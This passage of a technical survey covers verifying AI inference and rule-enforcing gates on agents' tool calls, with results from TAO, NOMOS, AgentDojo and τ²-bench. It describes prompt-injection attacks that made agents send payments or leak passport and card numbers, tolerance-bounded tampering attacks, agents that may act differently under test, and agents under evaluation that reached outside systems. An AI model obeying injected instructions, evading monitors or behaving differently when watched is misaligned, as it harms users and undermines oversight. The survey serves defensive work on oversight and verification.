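An auditor who has the model and the same hardware and software as the operator can rerun an input and compare the outputs bit for bit. A match shows that the operator's output is what the audited configuration gives for that input. The auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's hardware, but the result covers only the inputs checked.

Most language-model servers can't reproduce their outputs this way. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, which can change how the results are rounded.

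Batch-invariant routines keep the order of operations fixed, but they are considerably slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. In *CoRun* (2026), one matrix multiplication took up to 36.2 times as long. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one set of routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent. A later version reduced the loss to about 34 per cent, although *IsoMoE* (2026) cites losses of up to 52 per cent for other models.

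*CoRun* and *BlockLock* (2026) instead control how the server groups requests. *BlockLock* exactly reproduced the tokens and the 20 highest scores at each step on each of three hardware platforms, but it did not compare runs between platforms. A robot that processes one camera image at a time avoids the batching problem, but its auditor still needs matching hardware.

### Proving an inference cryptographically

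A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from a particular model without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them much as a hash does, and then proves that it used those weights to compute the output. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves each layer separately and uses hashes to link one layer's output to the next layer's input. The verifier also checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model.

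Relying on a cryptographic proof of inference requires trusting the cryptography and the proof software, but not the provider's hardware. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a recent system can prove 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. A robot that makes ten decisions a second could use such proofs only for selected decisions, and only after making them.

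*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a protocol that takes about 12 milliseconds to verify. It is faster because it replaces the cryptographic assumptions with a weaker assumption about how well different models can be told apart.

### Comparing outputs through an interface

A user who can reach a model only through an interface has to judge it by its outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects answers from the interface and from a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test needs many answers because even identical copies of a model choose tokens at random, so their answers differ.

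Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this randomness by having both sides use the same seed, the number that determines a program's random choices:

1. The provider answers a prompt using the agreed seed.
2. The verifier runs the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model to get the scores for every possible token at each position.
3. The verifier adds the random numbers that the seed produces and finds the token that should have won at each position.
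4. If the provider chose another token, the verifier records how far behind it was. A gap of 0.01 may be rounding, but many gaps of 2 or 3 suggest a different model or setting.

Over 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest set-ups. The ranking score for distinguishing a 4-bit model from the correct one exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model on mixed hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a slight increase in sampling randomness even with 10,000 tokens.

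The team also checked five companies that served the same Llama model. Two gave results consistent with their advertised number formats. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two used an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The test can show that a configuration differs from the reference, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

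*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a 4-bit substitute was detectable in 42 per cent of its answers to a suitable prompt. If a provider diverted one request in ten to such a substitute, each query would have a 4.2 per cent chance of exposing it, and an auditor would need about 72 queries for a 95 per cent chance of detection. This ignores false alarms, so a practical test may need more. On a prompt with less varied answers, the detection rate was only 6 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

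Regular monitoring can be cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities, because a tiny change in the model then has a large effect on the answers. This costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only output tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of further training if the interface returns token probabilities, but only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway did so.

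None of these tests proves that the model is unchanged if the provider is determined to hide a change. A provider who recognises the test prompts can make the new model answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly.

### How TAO narrows a dispute to one operation

Exact reproduction rejects honest results from different hardware, and most cryptographic systems convert floating-point numbers to whole numbers. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, propose a protocol that keeps ordinary floating-point arithmetic and accepts small differences:

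1. **Set-up.** The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the graph of operations. The owner also runs sample inputs on several kinds of graphics processor, records how much each operation's results differ, and multiplies these differences by three to get the tolerances.
2. **Normal use.** The provider runs the model and publishes a hash covering the weights, graph, input, output, device type, software versions and number formats. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
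3. **Dispute.** A challenger who reruns the model and gets a result outside the tolerances can object. The provider splits the graph into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside its tolerance, and they split that part again.
4. **Decision.** When one operation is left, both sides agree on its inputs. If the provider's output differs from a reference calculation by more than a theoretical rounding limit, the provider loses. If it is within that limit, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the tighter measured tolerances.

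Repeatedly halving a graph of 2,048 operations isolates a single operation in 11 rounds. In the tests, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger's total computation was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of one ordinary run. Without a dispute, the required settings slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3 per cent.

Users have to trust that somebody will check and that most of the committee is honest. The provider pays a deposit, which it loses if a check exposes cheating. If cheating saves 1 cent and checks catch it 5 per cent of the time, the penalty must exceed 20 cents to make cheating unprofitable on average. The penalty may deter a company from using a cheaper model, but it can't undo what a robot has already done in response to a wrong output.

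### Why a tolerated difference can still be unsafe

TAO's tolerances come from the differences between honest processors. They have no connection to the margin of any safety proof.

Yao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change a model's answer while keeping every operation within its tolerance. With the measured tolerances, no attack succeeded on any of three models. The attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B reduced the winning token's lead by about 0.8 on average, but failed because even the closest group of target tokens trailed by roughly 18. If "stop" leads "drive" by only 0.5, a reduction of 0.8 could reverse the decision.

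The theoretical limits are looser. Attacks within the worst-case limits succeeded up to 58.6 per cent of the time on one model. TAO therefore uses tighter limits that assume independent rounding errors, which reduced the highest success rate on any model to 2.4 per cent. The committee's stricter check is meant to catch the remaining attacks.

TAO also checks each operation separately and doesn't calculate how far all the permitted errors together could move the final output, so the auditor has no limit to compare with the verified margin. For near-ties, Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a rule in advance so that honest machines choose the same answer. A robot's operator would have to make sure the rule chooses "stop", since an alphabetical rule, for example, would choose "drive" over "stop".

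### Which changes call for a new audit

When one item in the manifest changes, the operator can often still rely on part of the audit. The last column of the table assumes that hashes or attestation show that the other items have not changed.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Least evidence needed to keep relying on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All proofs and tests of the policy | A new policy audit, or a proven limit on the change in output that is below the margin. A separate shield's audit still applies |
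| Precision | Proofs with too little margin, and test results | A proven error limit below the margin, or verification of the new version. For test results, a differential test |
| Compiler or library | The link between the verified model and the program | Validation of the new build. A differential test supports only a statistical claim |
| Hardware | Rounding limits and timing | An error limit that covers the new order of operations, and new evidence that the control cycle finishes in time |
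| Preprocessing or sensors | The input set and the state estimate | Proof that the network's inputs stay within the audited set, and a new error limit for the sensors |
| System prompt or sampling settings | Tests of the policy's behaviour | New tests with the exact prompt and settings |
| Tools or actuators | The list of permitted actions and the no-bypass condition | An audit of what the new tool can do, and proof that every use passes through the shield |
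| Shield settings | The shield's safety proof | A check that the proof covers the new values |
| Operating domain | Assumptions about the environment, and test results | A new check of each assumption, and tests in the new setting |

Evidence that the running model is the audited one doesn't address the last row. If the operator moves the robot to a building with glass doors, every hash still matches, even though the audit may have assumed no glass doors.

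## How far do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent's operating domain changes with almost every conversation, because customers write whatever they like and the files and websites the agent reads keep changing. The model acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool (such as one that pays a refund) and gives its arguments (such as the order number and the amount). Ordinary software then carries out the call.

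Engineers can place a gate between the model and its tools. The gate is a shield that checks each tool call against a set of rules. If it blocks a call, it returns an error message, and the model can try something else. Baheri and Wei tested a gate like this on a simulated file system.

The fallback is usually to skip the call, which isn't always safe. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the gate then refuses the replacement booking, the customer has no flight. To avoid this, the gate would have to check that the replacement is permitted and available before allowing the cancellation.

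### A refund limit that needs a memory

Suppose a shop's agent may refund at most 100 dollars per order, and it proposes three refunds of 60 dollars on the same order. A gate that checks each call separately finds that 60 is less than 100 and allows all three. A gate that keeps a running total allows only the first:

| Call | Checking single calls | Total paid | Keeping a total | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
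| First 60 dollars | Allows | 60 | Allows, since 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | 60 |
| Second 60 dollars | Allows | 120 | Refuses, since 60 + 60 > 100 | 60 |
| Third 60 dollars | Allows | 180 | Refuses | 60 |

The agent can still refund the remaining 40 dollars. If R is the total so far, the gate allows a refund of x only if x is positive and R + x ≤ 100. The total starts at zero and no permitted refund takes it past 100, so it stays within the limit whatever the model proposes. The argument for the robot and the obstacle is of the same kind.

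The gate must require x to be positive because a "refund" of −60 dollars would lower the total and allow more refunds. It should also read the total from the shop's payment records, since an employee may already have refunded part of the order. If the payment service doesn't respond, the gate must count the refund as paid until there is evidence that it wasn't.

### Rule languages for tool calls

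A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and the response if they hold. The response can be a fixed action or an instruction to the model to correct its own plan. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) provides a language for rules about state and the sequence of actions, such as "look up the order before refunding it", and enforces them while the model is still generating a tool call.

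*MENTOR* (2026) derives its shield from a written procedure manual. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent feedback on which earlier step is missing or how to fix the arguments. A second language model translates requests and tool outputs into labels the shield can use, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules before deployment, but the gate that enforces them runs without one. A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks a call while some condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until some condition holds. When information is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler gives priority to preconditions for requirements such as customer consent.

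The gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't unlock a payment by saying that the customer has agreed to it.

### How well the gates worked in tests

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a bill or a message, to make it do something the user didn't ask for. The agent was an open model with 26 billion parameters. In the next table, the first two rows give the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule, and the other rows give the share of attacks that succeeded. The AgentDojo task columns come from runs without attacks.

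| Test | Violations or attacks, no gate | With gate | Tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail service | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Yu and colleagues measured the first two rows with a separate set of handwritten rules to keep the evaluation independent of the gate. The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate as without it, because the gate blocked 226 attempts. The agent still completed more tasks, since many of the blocked changes would have spoiled the result. The gain on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the agent became significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in a row.

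The gate reduced the agent's usefulness most where legitimate work resembles an attack. One of the main rules requires the user to have named the target of an action. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the gate blocks the payment, just as it would block a payment to an attacker's account number in the same file. In the workplace-chat test, blocking actions for this reason made the agent almost useless.

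Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed the gate, and their paper is a preprint. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote their own. They also designed parts of the system with AgentDojo's chat, travel and office tests in mind. The airline and retail results are better evidence because those policies came with their benchmark.

The gate took about 3 microseconds per decision. For comparison, the team built a verifier in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change. It completed about as many tasks as the gate, but the average run took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3.

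### From written policy to formal rule to code

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe a system that translates a policy in two steps. A language model first writes the policy as formal rules in Lean, and then writes code that checks those rules. Each step can introduce an error:

- **The formal rule may not match the written policy.** "At most 100 dollars per order" could become "every refund is at most 100 dollars", which permits all three 60-dollar refunds.
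- **The code may not match the formal rule.** The rule may limit the total correctly while the code forgets to count refunds paid to gift cards.

The language model also has to write a proof that the code gives the answer the formal rule requires on every input. Lean checks the proof, which removes the second kind of error. Nothing can prove that a formal rule means the same as an English sentence, so a person has to compare them. That comparison is much less work than reviewing all the code.

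Yu and colleagues give several examples of the first kind of error. A rule that customers must identify themselves before any action also blocked the two tools that identify customers, so no customer could satisfy it. Simple automatic checks caught this error and others like it. Without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked as intended.

Some incorrect rules still run without software errors. For example, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a rule against requesting payment for overdue bills. The team found the mistake by replaying the rule on old conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

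Comparing two rule sets can miss a misreading they share. The airline's policy forbids changing basic-economy flights but permits an upgrade to a better cabin. The generated rule blocked both changes and upgrades, and so did the handwritten rule the team used to check it. The team noticed the error only when they examined individual refusals.

The policy may also be incomplete. In a telecoms test from τ²-bench, the written policy allowed at most 2 gigabytes of extra data, but the correct answer was exactly 2. The table shows how Bhat and colleagues' results changed as they added other sources of rules. The agent had all the customer's information from the start. The last column compares the amount of text it generated with the amount the unchecked agent generated.

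| Checks | Tasks completed | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| Written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Policy and recurring failures in earlier runs | 71.1% | 97% |
| Those, plus a list of the calls each request needs | 87.7% | 97% |
| The same, with policy code proved in Lean | 83.8% | 112% |

The written policy accounted for only about 10 of the 55 percentage points gained. The rest came from rules that an operator would have to discover by watching the agent work. Rules learned from one benchmark may help less elsewhere.

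A correct rule also needs correct inputs. The system reads a tool call's name and arguments directly, and Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 calls. A small language model extracts other facts from the customer's messages. It made no mistakes on 398 values, which by the 3/n rule supports an error rate of at most about 0.75 per cent. If the model fails to find a value, the verifier returns "unknown" and the agent carries on. VeriPhy stops the robot on "unknown", and a gate on payments should likewise block the payment.

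### The gap between checking and acting

A gate approves a call before the tool carries it out, so the facts behind the approval may change in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose two copies of the refund agent handle the same order. Each gate correctly reads a refund total of zero, applies the right rule, and approves 60 dollars, so the customer receives 120 dollars.

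*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two studies of this problem in agents. One of them, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source web-browsing agents. In one test, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost at most 600 dollars. The page showed a price of 500 dollars while the agent was deciding, then changed it to 700 before the agent clicked. Every agent failed at least one type of test. Agents that select a button by its identity instead of its position on the screen often coped when the page layout moved, but selecting by identity doesn't help if only the price changes.

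The other study, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and found that 56 could go wrong if something changed between the calls. An automatic detector caught only 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences that the study's agent planned. Combining all the study's defences reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence from 12 to 8 per cent.

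Engineers have three usual remedies, and the refund agent could use all of them:

- **Atomic execution** combines the check and the action in one indivisible step. The payment database adds a refund only if the new total is at most 100 dollars, and handles one request at a time. The second copy of the agent then finds a total of 60 and gets a refusal.
- **Rechecking at the point of use** shortens the gap. If a manager approves a file of refunds, the payment program can compare the file's hash with the approved one, then pay from the copy it has just checked.
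- **Narrow permissions** limit the damage if the other two fail. The agent's payment account might be unable to send more than 100 dollars at once or pay anyone except the original buyer.

Only locking the data closes the gap between check and use completely, and the system that holds the data has to support it. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tools into single tools, which cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Merging removes the model's thinking time between the two steps, but without a lock, another program could still change the data in the remaining 0.07 seconds.

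A browser agent can't stop a website from changing while it decides what to do. Jiang and colleagues therefore record every relevant change to the page while the agent is thinking, and cancel the action if they find one. This reduces the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. However, the method may often stop the agent on pages with moving advertisements, and it can't detect a new price on the seller's server that the page doesn't yet show.

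A customer's consent can also go out of date. The gate in *NOMOS* accepts each confirmation for only one attempt at a change, so the agent must ask the customer again before retrying a failed payment.

### What an evaluation of an agent can establish

A proof about the agent itself would have to cover every conversation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that applying formal verification directly to large models raises severe problems of scale and specification. The 26-billion-parameter agent in the tests above is nearly 190 times the size of the largest network in the 2025 verification competition, and nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer. Developers therefore evaluate agents on sampled tasks.

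Such an evaluation has the same limits as any other test campaign. The banking gate let no attack succeed in 288 trials, which would support an attack success rate of at most about 1 per cent if the trials were independent. But the trials combined only 16 tasks with nine attack goals, with each pair run twice.

Agents change more often than most tested systems because an operator can rewrite the instructions or add a tool in minutes. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with a different model as both agent and customer, the violation rate without a gate rose from 66.3 to 86.9 per cent. The same ten rules reduced it to 7.1 per cent, although that figure is based on only 28 changes.

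A benchmark's score may also fail to show whether the agent broke a rule or did harm. In the retail test without a gate, 52 of the 239 runs that the benchmark counted as successful contained a rule violation. In the workplace-chat test with the second model, the gate blocked every harmful call, but AgentDojo still counted 11 attacks as successful because it scored what the agent attempted.

An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. Simulated customers and invented company names can reveal that a conversation isn't real. If the model responds to such clues, its test results come from a different distribution than its behavior in deployment, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

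Evaluators also rely on the test environment to contain the agent, so they must check that it is isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and the *Brief independent investigation* by the evaluation organisation METR (August 2026).

### What a gate can guarantee, and which harms its rules miss

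The refund gate can guarantee that no order receives more than 100 dollars, however the agent performed in its evaluation and whether or not it behaves differently under test. The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- Every refund passes through the gate, including those that staff make by hand.
- The gate checks and updates the total in one step.
- The payment records are correct and assign each refund to the right order.
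- The code matches the rule, and the running gate is the one that the auditors examined.

Repeated attempts don't weaken the guarantee, because the rule gives the same answer each time until the total changes.

Some harms get through because nobody wrote a rule against them. An agent that refunds 100 dollars on each of 10,000 orders pays out a million dollars without breaking the per-order limit. A daily cap would prevent this, and the gate could enforce it just as easily.

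In the banking test, the gate let the agent pay anyone who already appeared in the account's history. In 8 of the 288 trials, the agent responded to an attack by sending money to one of these people. In one run with the second model, the agent sent four payments of $10,000 to a known recipient, although the user had only asked a question. Checking the total alone would not have revealed that the user never wanted the payments. To detect that, the gate needs a rule that links each payment to a user request, which Yu and colleagues have not yet tested.

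Other harms depend on meaning that a rule can't easily capture. In one travel test, the user asked the agent to send an email to a certain address, and an attacker's instructions made it send the user's passport and credit-card numbers there. The gate allowed the message because the recipient was correct. A rule could search for card numbers, but it couldn't recognise everything the user would want to keep private. Vague rules can also make a gate too strict. One safety benchmark includes a warning against using tools before obtaining "the necessary information", and the checks that Bhat and colleagues generated from its descriptions blocked some legitimate calls.

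A gate on tool calls also cannot catch harm in the agent's reply. Four of the five successful attacks in the travel test only made the agent recommend a particular hotel. A refund agent could likewise tell a customer that a faulty heater is safe to use. To reduce such harms, the operator has to evaluate the agent's answers, filter them or have a person review them, and any of these methods can miss a harmful reply.
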